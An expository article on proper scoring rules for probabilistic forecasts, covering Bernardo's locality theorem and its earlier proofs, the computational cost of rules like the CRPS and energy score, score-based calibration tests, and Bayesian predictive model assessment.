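This argument requires the densities to have an agreed value at each point, as explained earlier, and the expected penalties to be finite so that they can be compared. In *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, Ehm and Gneiting (2012) also require every density to be strictly positive, so that its logarithm exists everywhere. They state propriety relative to a specified class of permitted forecasts.

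The theorem can fail when the class of allowed forecasts is too restricted. Suppose every Heathrow forecast must be a normal distribution with standard deviation 2°C, so forecasters choose only the mean. If the temperature is 17°C and a forecast has a density of 0.121 there, its mean must be 15°C or 19°C, an error of 2°C either way. The density at the outcome therefore determines the absolute error of the mean, so absolute error is a strictly local rule within this class. It is also strictly proper there, because the mean of a normal distribution is its median, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Yet it is not of the form A log p(y) + B(y). The proof fails because forecasters cannot vary the density at one point independently of its value at another.

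The theorem also follows from the separable Bregman scores in the previous section. Parry and colleagues report that these are the only proper rules whose penalty is a function of p(y) minus a term for the forecast as a whole. For the rule to be strictly local, the second term must be the same for every forecast. On the real line, this requires φ(u) − uφ′(u) to be a constant multiple of u, say Au. Differentiating both sides gives φ″(u) = −A/u, so φ′(u) is −A log u plus a constant. The part of the penalty that depends on the outcome is φ′(p(y)), so the rule is again the logarithmic score.

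### Expected gain in utility and expected information

Bernardo's formula gives the value of an experiment before anyone runs it. Let π(θ) be the scientist's belief beforehand, known as the prior. Honesty is the best policy, so without the experiment the scientist would report π and expect a utility of

∫π(θ)[A log π(θ) + B(θ)]dθ = −A H(π) + E[B(θ)],

where H(π) = −∫π(θ) log π(θ)dθ is the Shannon entropy, the self-expected score of the logarithmic rule.

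After a result y, the scientist holds an updated belief, the posterior π(θ | y), and the same calculation applies to it. The gain in expected utility from seeing y is therefore

A[H(π) − H(π(· | y))] + E[B(θ) | y] − E[B(θ)].

To value the experiment in advance, we average this over the results it might produce. Posterior beliefs average out to the prior, so the average of E[B(θ) | y] is E[B(θ)] and the last two terms cancel. What remains is

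A × [H(π) − average of H(π(· | y))].

The quantity in brackets is Lindley's expected information gain. Since A is a positive constant, the experiment with the highest expected information gain also has the highest expected utility. A scientist who accepts the premises can therefore rank experiments without knowing A or B.

The earlier example, in which an experimenter's test moves the probability of a hypothesis from 0.7 to about 0.90 or 0.37, shows how B drops out. The entropy is 0.611 before the test and 0.447 on average after it, so the expected information gain is 0.164. Suppose the experimenter also receives an extra utility of 5 whenever the hypothesis is true. Before the test, this bonus has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. A positive result, which has probability 0.62, raises the expected value to 4.52, and a negative result, which has probability 0.38, lowers it to 1.84. The average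 is still 3.5 because the experimenter learns more about whether the hypothesis is true, but running the test doesn't make the bonus more likely.

A yes-or-no hypothesis illustrates the cancellation but does not justify the logarithm, because the Brier score is also strictly local when there are only two outcomes. McCutcheon describes a game with more possibilities, in which one player thinks of a number from 1 to 1024 and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Asking whether the number is greater than 512 halves the possibilities whatever the answer, a gain of 1 bit using base-2 logarithms. Asking whether it is greater than 256 gains 2 bits if the answer is no but only 0.415 bits if the answer is yes. Yes is three times as likely, so the expected gain is 0.811 bits. Asking whether the number is exactly 1 has an expected gain of about 0.011 bits.

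Under the Brier score, all three questions have the same expected gain. With n equally likely numbers, the self-expected Brier score is 1 − 1/n. A question that splits them into groups of k and n − k leaves an average self-expected score of

(k/n)(1 − 1/k) + ((n − k)/n)(1 − 1/(n − k)) = 1 − 2/n.

The gain in Brier score is 1/n for every k, or 1/1024 in this game. Locality therefore affects which experiment the scientist chooses. The question that halves the possibilities is best under the logarithmic score, but no better than a guess at a single number under the Brier score.

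The Brier score's equal treatment of the questions makes sense for some purposes. *Changes in Utility as Information* considers a person who must name one value of θ and receives a utility of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In the number game, any question raises the chance of naming the right number from 1/1024 to 2/1024, however it divides the possibilities, so all the questions are equally useful to a player with one question and one guess. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. By that standard, the measures based on the Brier score and on naming one value are as valid as Shannon's. Bernardo's argument selects Shannon's measure by also requiring locality.

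### Earlier and later proofs

Mathematicians had proved the theorem for a finite number of outcomes well before 1979. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in a 1952 paper, *Rational Decisions*. Aczel and Ostrowski's *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality* lists that paper among several works that together had interpreted the honesty condition and proved the theorem for differentiable penalties. In one interpretation they describe, a customer pays an expert according to the probability the expert gave to what happened, and wants a payment rule that keeps the expert honest.

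The computer scientist John McCarthy announced the theorem in 1956, in a short paper about paying a weatherman for forecasts, and credited it to the mathematician Andrew Gleason. According to Aczel and Ostrowski, McCarthy gave no proof and left out the restriction to more than two outcomes, without which the theorem is false. Their counterexample is a reward of 2p − p², where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. This equals 1 − (1 − p)², so it is the two-outcome Brier score written as a reward. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Gleason had pointed out an error in the two-outcome case, but that he himself had lost interest by then and "never understood exactly what was at issue".

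Shuford, Albert and Massengill, in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), came to the problem from educational testing. They wanted scoring systems under which students state probabilities for the possible answers and can maximise their expected score only by being honest. For more than two answers, they proved that a differentiable score which depends only on the probability given to the correct answer must be logarithmic. They did not recommend it for students, because a student who gives the correct answer a probability of zero would score minus infinity. Leonard Savage also covered the logarithmic case in a 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities.

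These proofs assumed that the penalty is differentiable everywhere. Aczel conjectured in 1968 that the assumption was unnecessary, and Pál Fischer proved it in 1972. Alfréd Rényi wrote a more elegant proof but died before publishing it, and Gleason later found a proof independently. Aczel and Ostrowski published two shortened versions of Rényi's argument in 1973.

The first of these compares two forecasters. One believes x for the first category and y for the second, and the other believes x + δ and y − δ. They agree about all the other categories. Under a proper rule, neither can gain by submitting the other's report. Write Δ for s(x + δ) − s(x), the change in penalty at x, and D for s(y) − s(y − δ), the change at y. In terms of penalties, the two conditions are

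xΔ ≥ yD and (x + δ)Δ ≤ (y − δ)D.

Together the two inequalities imply that Δ cannot be positive, so the penalty never rises when the forecaster gives the outcome more probability. By a standard theorem, a function that never rises has a slope at almost every point. If y is one of those points, dividing both inequalities by δ and letting δ shrink to zero shows that the slope just to the right of x is y s′(y)/x. Similar comparisons give the same slope to the left. So s has a slope at every x, and x s′(x) is constant as before. With at least three outcomes, propriety therefore rules out jumps like those in McCutcheon's surcharge example.

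McCutcheon proved a version of this result again in *Philosophy of Science*, strengthening the theorem of Shuford and colleagues. That paper does not cite Fischer or Aczel and Ostrowski. It also assumes that the penalty falls strictly as the probability rises, which the 1973 proof does not require.

Fischer (1977), in *On some new generalizations of Shannon's inequality*, later weakened the honesty requirement as well, so that the honesty inequality has to hold only between distributions that rank the categories in the same order. The slope argument still works for differentiable penalties, because it compares an honest report only with reports very close to it, and a small enough change does not alter the ranking.

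By 1979 the finite theorem was therefore well established. *Changes in Utility as Information* notes that in 1969 Good had already discussed treating a report as a decision with a logarithmic utility. The theorem carries Bernardo's name mainly for the continuous case. Ehm and Gneiting cite his 1979 paper for it, and Parry and colleagues cite both that paper and a 2007 paper by Dawid.

### Bernardo's defence of locality

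Bernardo defends locality on page 689, in a sentence that Ehm and Gneiting quote. He writes that, when judging the worth of a scientist's final conclusions, one should take into account "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". For a continuous quantity, the limit described earlier gives the density at the true value as the interval shrinks.

This defence is a judgement about what should count in evaluating a scientific conclusion. Suppose that two scientists give the true dose the same density, but one puts most of the remaining probability on nearby doses and the other puts it on doses ten times too high. On Bernardo's view, their conclusions are equally good. Someone who thinks the first scientist did better can reject locality and still accept the theorem, because the theorem assumes locality. Locality therefore needs a separate argument. The blog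 post *Expected Information as Expected Utility* describes locality as reasonable but "admittedly not as easy to motivate as properness".

McCutcheon offers further arguments for locality. One is that a score should rank forecasts by how strongly the evidence confirms them, a connection McCutcheon credits Bernardo and others with noting. Another is that non-local rules become too hard to compute when there are very many possible outcomes. This second argument is McCutcheon's own, since the sentence from page 689 of Bernardo's paper concerns the merit of a conclusion, not the computation needed to score it.

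Some writers state the theorem without its locality premise. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a paper on a theory of behaviour called active inference, describes the logarithmic score as "the unique strictly proper scoring rule" that rewards accurate forecasting. The Brier and spherical scores are also strictly proper, so the statement is false without the locality premise.

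## How the form of a rule fixes the number of integrals

McCutcheon's objection that non-local rules are hard to compute depends on how many integrals each rule needs and whether any integral is nested inside another. The counts below assume that a program can evaluate p(x) and F(x) at any x, as well as the density q(x) and distribution function G(x) of Q, the distribution that generates the outcomes. They include only integrals over possible outcomes. If p is itself an average over a model's uncertain parameters, each evaluation of p requires a further integral, whether the rule is local or non-local.

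### Three positions for the inner integral

The logarithmic score has no inner integral, so a realised score takes one evaluation of p and the expected score takes one integral, −∫q(y) log p(y)dy.

The quadratic score contains ∫p(x)²dx, which has the same value whatever the outcome. Averaging the score over Q gives

S(P, Q) = ∫p(x)²dx − 2∫p(y)q(y)dy.

These two integrals stand side by side. On a grid of 200 points they take 400 evaluations, whereas recomputing the first one for every outcome would take 40,000. Because both run over the same outcomes, they also merge into one integral, ∫p(x)[p(x) − 2q(x)]dx. Parry and colleagues derive the same result for all separable Bregman scores, the family built from a concave function φ:

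S(P, Q) = ∫[(q(x) − p(x))φ′(p(x)) + φ(p(x))]dx.

The expected quadratic score therefore takes one integral, like the expected logarithmic score. If Q equals P, the formula reduces to ∫φ(p(x))dx, so the self-expected quadratic score is −∫p(x)²dx.

The spherical score divides by the square root of ∫p(x)²dx. Its expected score is −∫p(y)q(y)dy / √(∫p(x)²dx). The square root is taken after integrating, so the two integrals must be computed separately, but each only once. The self-expected score is −√(∫p(x)²dx), which needs only one integral.

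The integral over thresholds in the CRPS depends on the outcome y, because the step function jumps at y. Computing the expected CRPS directly therefore requires an integral over thresholds inside an integral over outcomes. Realised scores also require more integrals under the CRPS. If a forecaster issues the same distribution on 1,000 days, the quadratic score needs ∫p(x)²dx once, while the CRPS needs a new integral for each day.

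The energy score contains one integral that changes with y, the average distance E‖X − y‖, and one that does not, ½E‖X − X′‖. The second is a double integral over all pairs of possible outcomes, but a program has to compute it only once per forecast.

| Rule | Realised score | Expected score, evaluated directly | Expected score, simplified | Self-expected score, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
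| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic | 1, the same for every y | 2, not nested | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 1, the same for every y | 2, not nested | 2, not nested | 1 |
| CRPS | 1, different for each y | 2, nested | 1 | 1 |
| Energy | 1 that changes with y, plus 1 double | 2, nested, plus 1 double | 1 double | 1 double |

The self-expected score takes one integral for each of the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores and the CRPS, so locality does not reduce the number of integrals in this case. The counts for the CRPS depend on changing the order of integration.

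### Expected CRPS as a single integral

The river gauge example shows how the change works when forecast A is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the outcomes follow forecast C, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The ranked probability score is the sum of the squared gaps at the low and medium levels, because the gap at the high level is always zero.

| Outcome | Probability under C | Squared gap at low | Squared gap at medium | Score |
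|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Average under C | | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

In direct evaluation, we compute the score in each row and then average the last column. Averaging the squared gap at each level first and then adding the two averages, 0.25 and 0.21, gives the same 0.46. The second method is quicker because we don't have to list the outcomes. At the medium level, forecast A has a cumulative probability of 0.9, and the target is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so the average squared gap is (0.9 − 0.75)² + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.21.

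The same calculation works at any threshold x on a continuous scale. The indicator 1{Y ≤ x} equals 1 with probability G(x), so the average of (F(x) − 1{Y ≤ x})² is

F(x)² − 2F(x)G(x) + G(x) = (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

Integrating over x gives the expected CRPS:

S(P, Q) = ∫[(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x))]dx.

If the forecast P has distribution function F and the outcome is drawn from Q with distribution function G, the expected CRPS is S(P, Q) = ∫(F(x) − G(x))²dx + ∫G(x)(1 − G(x))dx. To derive this, we take the expectation inside the CRPS integral, which is valid because the squared gap is never negative. The second term does not involve the forecast, and the first is zero only if F and G agree. Dombry and Zaoui (2024) use this identity in *Distributional regression* to show that the CRPS is strictly proper. The divergence S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q) is therefore ∫(F(x) − G(x))²dx, and the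 self-expected score S(P, P) is ∫F(x)(1 − F(x))dx.

F(x)(1 − F(x)) is the self-expected Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most x?", so the self-expected CRPS adds up a forecast's uncertainty about every such question. This total can be infinite. Dombry and Zaoui assume that the absolute value of the outcome has a finite average. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, violates this assumption. Its F(x)(1 − F(x)) shrinks only in proportion to 1/x, so its self-expected CRPS is infinite, although its self-expected logarithmic and quadratic scores are finite (2.53 and −0.159).

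Nothing in the exchange depends on squaring the gap. scoringrules describes a general recipe that applies a proper two-outcome score S₀ at each threshold and integrates the results. At threshold x there are only two cases to average, so the expected score is always the single integral

∫[G(x)S₀(F(x), 1) + (1 − G(x))S₀(F(x), 0)]dx,

with a weight function inside if the user wants to emphasise some thresholds. This covers the threshold-weighted CRPS and the continuous version of the ranked logarithmic score.

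Some rules use a self-expected score as an ingredient. Bolin and Wallin show that their scaled CRPS depends on the forecast only through its realised CRPS and its self-expected CRPS. As a penalty it is

½[1 + CRPS(P, y)/CRPS(P, P) + log(2 CRPS(P, P))].

Computing a realised score therefore takes two integrals, one that depends on y and one that does not. Without the exchange, the second would be a double integral.

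### The identities applied to normal distributions

Let P be the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), and let Q be N(0, 4), which has the same mean and twice the standard deviation. A forecaster who issues P is overconfident if outcomes follow Q.

| Rule | S(P, P) | S(P, Q) | S(Q, Q) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.419 | 2.919 | 2.112 | 0.807 |
| Quadratic | −0.282 | −0.075 | −0.141 | 0.066 |
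| Spherical | −0.531 | −0.336 | −0.376 | 0.040 |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 1.220 | 1.128 | 0.092 |

For the logarithmic score, −log p(y) equals ½ log(2π) + y²/2. The average of y² is 1 under P and 4 under Q, so the expected score is 0.919 + 0.5 = 1.419 under P and 0.919 + 2 = 2.919 under Q. For the quadratic score, ∫p(x)²dx is 1/(2√π) = 0.282. The cross term ∫p(y)q(y)dy equals the density of N(0, 5) at zero, which is 0.178. The score subtracts twice this term, so S(P, Q) is 0.282 − 0.357 = −0.075.

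The distance form gives an independent check on the CRPS. If X comes from P and Y from Q, their difference has variance 5, and the mean of its absolute value is √(10/π) = 1.784. Subtracting half the mean distance between two draws from P, which is 0.564, gives 1.220. The single-integral formula gives the same total as the sum of 1.128 from G(x)(1 − G(x)) and 0.092 from (F(x) − G(x))².

The single integral is also easy to compute. Adding the values of F(x)(1 − F(x)) at the nine integers from −4 to 4 gives 0.5642, which is correct to four decimal places. The nested calculation on the same grid would take 81 evaluations.

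### Closed-form scores

For many common forecasts the integral in a realised CRPS has an exact formula. If the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then with z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of N(0, 1). The Heathrow forecast of 15°C with a standard deviation of 2°C has z = 1 when the temperature is 17°C, which gives 2 × 0.602 = 1.20, as in the earlier comparison. With this formula a realised CRPS needs no numerical integral, so it is level with the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel list other forecasts with exact formulas, including the generalised extreme value distribution and forecasts whose F consists of straight-line segments. For the rest they suggest sampling or numerical integration.

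Exact formulas save the most work when people fit models by minimising the CRPS. Ensemble model output statistics, a method that Dombry and Zaoui discuss, corrects a set of weather-model runs by replacing it with a normal distribution. In its simplest version, the mean is a linear function of the runs' average and the variance is a linear function of their variance, which leaves four coefficients to fit. Trying 200 settings of the coefficients on 1,000 past cases requires 200,000 realised scores. The formula gives each score directly, while numerical integration on a 200-point grid would take 40 million evaluations of the integrand.

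Exact formulas can even reverse the usual order of difficulty. Wei and Meyer (2015), in *Expectation and variance of proper scoring rules for Poisson and NegBin*, provide code for forecasts of counts, such as weekly cases of a disease. For a Poisson forecast with mean μ, the self-expected ranked probability score is

μe^(−2μ)[I₀(2μ) + I₁(2μ)],

where I₀ and I₁ are Bessel functions, which standard software can evaluate. The self-expected logarithmic score is

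μ(1 − log μ) + Σₖ f(k) log k!,

where f(k) is the probability of count k. This sum has infinitely many terms. The code either stops once the remainder is negligible or, for means above 10 at the default accuracy, switches to an approximation. When μ is 1, the two scores are 0.524 and 1.305. So the local rule needs a sum here and the non-local rule does not.

The single-sum identity still shortens the calculation when there is no convenient formula. For negative binomial forecasts, which allow more variation than the Poisson, Wei and Meyer use a hypergeometric function in some cases and otherwise sum (i − j)f(i)f(j) over all pairs of counts with j below i. For counts up to 100, that sum has 5,050 terms, while the sum of F(k)(1 − F(k)) over k gives the same value with 101.

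### Outcomes with several components

The number of integrals needed for each of the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores does not change when the outcome is a vector, such as temperatures at d stations. But each integral then runs over d variables, so evaluating it on a grid quickly becomes impractical as d grows.

The single-integral form of the CRPS relies on the distance between two numbers being the length of the set of thresholds that separate them. Points in a plane have no such ordering, so the form does not carry over directly. scoringrules mentions a version that replaces F(x) by the probability that every component is at most the corresponding component of x. The exchange still works, but the unweighted integral is infinite. For two independent standard normal components, F is close to 0.5 when the second threshold is near 0 and the first is large, so F(1 − F) is close to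 0.25 over a strip of infinite area. The user therefore has to add weights that shrink far from the centre, and the choice of weights can affect which forecast scores better.

With the energy score, the expected score in distance form is

∬‖x − y‖p(x)[q(y) − ½p(y)]dx dy,

a double integral over two vectors, or 2d variables in all. On a grid this is as much work as a nested calculation. Monte Carlo avoids the nesting because each draw can be a pair of vectors.

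A different representation does restore the single integral. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the energy score in terms of the characteristic function, f_P(u) = E[exp(iu·X)], which records how a distribution varies at each frequency u. The score is a weighted integral of |exp(iu·y) − f_P(u)|² over u, with weight w(u) proportional to 1/‖u‖^(d+1). Averaging over Q at each frequency gives

S(P, Q) = ∫[|f_P(u) − f_Q(u)|² + 1 − |f_Q(u)|²]w(u)du,

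and a self-expected score of ∫(1 − |f_P(u)|²)w(u)du. This has the same structure as the formula for the CRPS. In both cases, the average squared gap between a fixed number and a random one equals the squared gap to the random number's mean plus its variance.

In one dimension the weight is 1/(2πu²), and for N(0, 1) the integral is again 0.564. For two independent standard normal components it is 0.886, which is half the mean distance between two draws. The formula is useful when the characteristic functions are known, as they are for normal distributions. Otherwise, each value of f_P(u) requires an integral over the forecast, so the integrals are nested again.

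Some non-local rules for vectors avoid the problem. For each pair of components, the variogram score takes the difference between |yᵢ − yⱼ|^r and its average under the forecast, where r is a chosen power, and then adds up the weighted squares of these differences. The forecast averages do not depend on the outcome, so a program computes them only once, and ten stations require 45 of them. However, Waghmare and Ziegel note that the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper.

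The Dawid–Sebastiani score depends on the forecast only through its mean vector and covariance matrix Σ. Its self-expected score is log det Σ + d, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the mean and covariance are known, the score requires no integrals, even though the rule is non-local.

### The variance of a score

Testing whether a forecaster's average score is surprisingly high requires the variance of the score as well as its mean. If the outcome is drawn from the forecast P, the variance of the logarithmic score is ∫p(y)(log p(y))²dy − S(P, P)², which requires one more single integral. For the quadratic score, the term ∫p(x)²dx does not depend on the outcome, so it does not add to the variance, which is 4[∫p(y)³dy − (∫p(y)²dy)²].

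The variance of the CRPS does not reduce to a single integral. The squared gap at threshold x equals F(x)² + (1 − 2F(x))1{Y ≤ x}. The mean of an integral is the integral of the means, but its variance includes the covariance between every pair of thresholds:

Var_Q[CRPS(P, Y)] = ∬(1 − 2F(x))(1 − 2F(x′))[G(min(x, x′)) − G(x)G(x′)]dx dx′.

Because a variance squares the inner integral, the two levels of integration do not merge into a single integral as they do in the linear cases that Rainforth and colleagues describe.

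One way to avoid the double integral is to use a closed-form score, because the program can then square the formula and average it with a single integral. For N(0, 1), the variance of the score is exactly 1/3 − (4 − 2√3)/π, or about 0.163, compared with 0.5 for the logarithmic score and 0.049 for the quadratic score.

The other method uses running totals. The CRPS is the integral of F(x)² below y plus the integral of (1 − F(x))² above y. When y moves up one grid point, the first integral gains one term and the second loses one, so a program can find the realised score at all 200 points of a grid with about 400 evaluations, and then average the squares. The formula for the variance is a double integral, but computing it can take much less work than that form suggests when outcomes have a natural order.

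### Calibration tests that use these quantities

Spiegelhalter's z statistic compares realised Brier scores with self-expected ones. The same construction works for any score whose mean and variance under the forecast are available:

z = Σ[S(Pᵢ, yᵢ) − S(Pᵢ, Pᵢ)] / √(ΣVᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the variance of S(Pᵢ, Y) when Y follows Pᵢ. For independent, calibrated forecasts, z is approximately standard normal in large samples. A large positive value means that the forecaster did worse than the forecasts implied, and a large negative value means that the forecasts were too cautious.

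Wei and Held developed tests of this kind for counts in 2014, and Wei and Meyer's code computes the means and variances for the logarithmic, ranked probability and Dawid–Sebastiani scores. The amount of computation depends on the rule. For a Poisson forecast with mean μ, the Dawid–Sebastiani score has mean 1 + log μ and variance 2 + 1/μ. The ranked probability score has an exact formula for its mean, but its variance requires a sum. A single sum is enough because the average distance from a count k to a Poisson draw also has an exact formula, (k − μ)(2F(k) − 1) + 2μf(k).

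Suppose a health agency issues a Poisson forecast with mean 1 for each of 100 weeks. There are no cases in 50 weeks, one case in 22, two in 12, three in 10 and four in 6. The average count is 1, so checking the mean would reveal no problem. But the average ranked probability score is 0.668, compared with a self-expected score of 0.524. The variance of a single score is 0.198, so z is 14.4/√19.8, or about 3.2. The average score is higher than expected because the counts vary more than they would under the Poisson forecast.

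The choice of denominator matters when forecasts differ from week to week. Meyer (2015), in *Calibration tests for count data based on proper scoring rules*, offers two versions. In the formula above, forecasts with highly variable scores dominate the total. The default version divides each difference by its own standard deviation before adding, so every forecast counts equally.

Held, Rufibach and Balabdaoui (2010) proposed a regression approach for continuous forecasts in *A Score Regression Approach to Assess Calibration of Continuous Probabilistic Predictions*. One way to use regression is to fit a line that predicts realised scores from self-expected scores. For a calibrated forecaster, the line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, point out that this fails if every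 forecast has the same self-expected score, because the slope can't be estimated without variation in that score.

The choice of score matters more when forecasts are vectors. *Calibration tests for multivariate Gaussian forecasts* (Wei, Balabdaoui and Held, 2017) bases its tests on two types of Dawid–Sebastiani score. For a normal forecast with d components, the outcome-dependent part of the ordinary version follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and variance 2d, so the test needs no numerical integration.

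The entropy test of Knüppel and colleagues also avoids the variance calculation. It applies a t-test to the differences between realised scores and their self-expected values. The test estimates the variance from the spread of these differences in the data, adjusting for correlation between successive forecasts. In their illustration, the true distribution is bivariate and has twice the variance that the forecast states. The average difference under the logarithmic score should then be 1, and a plot of 1,000 simulated differences shows a clearly positive mean.

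Their second test computes the fraction of draws from the forecast that would have scored at least as well as the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The amount of computation again depends on where the inner integral appears in the score. For a given forecast, the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores all improve as the density at the outcome rises, so they rank the draws identically and ∫p(x)²dx has no effect. With 5,000 draws, the test takes 5,000 density evaluations per forecast. For the energy score, the term ½E‖X − X′‖ cancels, but the test still requires the average distance from each draw to the rest of the forecast. With two sets of 5,000 draws, this takes 25 million distances. Knüppel and colleagues still recommend the energy score when the forecast density has no formula, because the distances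 can be computed from draws alone.

A test based on average scores can miss a wrong forecast. Suppose the forecast is N(0, 1) and outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and variance 0.64. The average of y² is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the same as if the forecast were correct, so the expected logarithmic score is also the same, at 1.419. Switching to the CRPS hardly helps, since its expected score is 0.568, compared with 0.564 if the forecast were correct. In an example from Knüppel and colleagues, outcomes are normal and the forecast is a heavier-tailed t distribution with the right mean and variance. The entropy test can detect this error with the logarithmic score but not with the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

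### When a non-local rule costs an extra integral

If p, F, q and G are again available at every point and none of the integrals has a closed form, a realised quadratic, spherical or CRPS penalty requires one more integral than a logarithmic penalty. The quadratic and spherical scores require this integral once per forecast, while the CRPS requires a new one for every pair of forecast and outcome. Non-local rules without an integral in their formula, such as the zero-one score, require no extra integral.

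For expected scores, many rules fit the form

S(P, y) = s(p(y)) + ∫h(x, y)dx,

where h may also depend on the forecast. Averaging over outcomes inside the integral gives

S(P, Q) = ∫q(y)s(p(y))dy + ∫h̄(x)dx, where h̄(x) is the average of h(x, Y) under Q.

The non-local part adds a second layer of integration exactly when computing h̄(x) at a given x requires an integral. For the quadratic score, h is p(x)², which does not depend on the outcome, so h̄ = h. For the CRPS, h̄(x) is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)), which needs only the known values F(x) and G(x). For the energy score in distance form, h̄(x) contains the average distance from x to an outcome drawn from Q, which is an integral over all outcomes, so a second layer is needed. The spherical score does not fit the form because it divides by its inner integral, but that integral is the same for every outcome, so the rule needs a second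 integral but no second layer of integration.

This condition applies to a particular formula for a rule, and a rule can have more than one. For example, the energy score has two layers of integration when written with distances, but only one when written with known characteristic functions.

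## Expected utility in Bayesian model assessment

The counts in the previous section assumed that a program can evaluate the forecast density p(y) at any y. For a Bayesian model, p(y) is usually an integral over the unknown parameters. The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of that integral, so its expected value can be harder to compute than that of some non-local rules.

### Prediction as a decision

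Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, treat prediction as a decision under uncertainty. The unknown state of the world is a future observation y. The action is a prediction, which can be a single number or a distribution P. A scoring rule gives the utility of predicting P when y occurs. The beliefs about y come from the "actual belief model", which the analyst has checked and accepts as a good description of the uncertainty. The survey uses utilities, so the formulas below reverse its signs to give penalties.

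If the model has parameters θ and the analyst has data D, the posterior predictive density is

q(y) = ∫p(y | θ)p(θ | D)dθ.

For example, an analyst has five past temperatures at Heathrow on the same date: 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18°C. She assumes that temperatures are normal with a known standard deviation of 2°C and an unknown mean θ, and treats all values of θ as equally plausible beforehand. The posterior for θ is then normal with mean 15 and variance 4/5 = 0.8. The posterior predictive distribution adds this variance to the variance of a single temperature, which is 4, to give N(15, 4.8). The integral over θ has a closed form in this model, but not in most applied models.

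The best action minimises the expected score S(P, Q). Under a strictly proper rule, the best action is to report Q itself, and the expected score is then the self-expected score S(Q, Q). With the logarithmic score, this is 2.203 for the Heathrow model, and any other report adds its Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q. If the analyst must give a single number and the penalty is squared error, the best action is to report the predictive mean, 15°C, and the expected penalty is the predictive variance, 4.8.

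### Assessing one model and choosing among several

Vehtari and Ojanen distinguish assessing a model from selecting one. In assessment, the analyst estimates how well their own belief model will predict, so P and Q are the same and the estimate is S(Q, Q). They note that an average logarithmic score is hard to interpret on its own, and advise reporting performance in terms that an expert in the application can use to compare the model with alternatives, such as carrying on as before.

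Selection compares candidate models, each with its own forecast P, by their expected scores under the belief model's Q. Suppose a candidate built from older records forecasts N(14, 4) for Heathrow. Its expected logarithmic score under Q is 2.337, which is 0.134 worse than reporting Q. The survey calls this approach reference predictive, because Q is the common reference for all candidates. A projection approach instead chooses the candidate's parameters that bring its forecast closest to Q. If the candidate's standard deviation must stay at 2°C but its mean is free, projection sets the mean to 15°C, which improves the expected score to 2.212.

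No candidate can beat the belief model under a strictly proper scoring rule, so an analyst who cares only about prediction has no reason to select anything else. Analysts usually select a model because they want a simpler one that predicts almost as well, for instance one that needs fewer measurements from each patient. Vehtari and Ojanen show that an analyst can account for this preference by adding a complexity penalty to the score.

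### The reasons given for a local rule

In their survey, Vehtari and Ojanen cite Bernardo and Smith's 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory* for the view that a scoring rule for prediction should be both proper and local, which leaves only the logarithmic score. They explain that the rule should be proper to ensure honest reports, and local because bad predictions of some outcomes may deserve harsher judgement than bad predictions of others.

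That reason does not support locality very well. A strictly local penalty can treat outcomes differently, but if it is also proper, it must have the form −A log p(y) + B(y), with the same A for every outcome. Halving the density at the outcome therefore adds 0.69A whichever outcome occurs, and B(y) depends on the outcome but not on the forecast. A non-local rule offers more freedom. In the river gauge example, multiplying the squared error for "high" by 10 and leaving the other two unchanged gives a score that is still strictly proper and penalises errors about high water more heavily.

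Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, describe Bernardo and Smith's position differently, saying that a local rule scores a prediction only by the plausibility it gave to the event that occurred. This is close to Bernardo's own 1979 defence, and is more a description of locality than an argument for it. Gelman and colleagues also give a reason for the logarithmic score that does not mention locality, which is that in large samples the model with the best expected logarithmic score also has the highest posterior probability.

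None of these reasons concerns computation. The survey does compare the computation needed to predict observations one at a time or jointly, to fit a model once or many times, and to place the logarithm inside or outside the parameter integral. But it is McCutcheon who argues that non-local rules require too much computation when there are many possible outcomes. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) makes a computational argument for a different group of local rules, which use derivatives of the density and, unlike the logarithmic score, do not require the constant that makes the density integrate to 1.

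### An integral over parameters inside an integral over outcomes

Substituting a model's posterior predictive density into the expected logarithmic score gives

S(P, Q) = −∫ log[∫p(y | θ)p(θ | D)dθ] q(y)dy.

The outer integral is over outcomes and the inner one is over parameters. Although q may also be an integral over parameters, it does not add a third layer to a Monte Carlo calculation, because the program needs only draws from Q. It can get each one by drawing a parameter value and then an outcome given that value. But it must evaluate p(y) at every outcome drawn, which takes 4 million density evaluations for 1,000 outcomes and 4,000 posterior draws of θ. Reusing the same 4,000 draws for every outcome saves sampling time but does not reduce that number.

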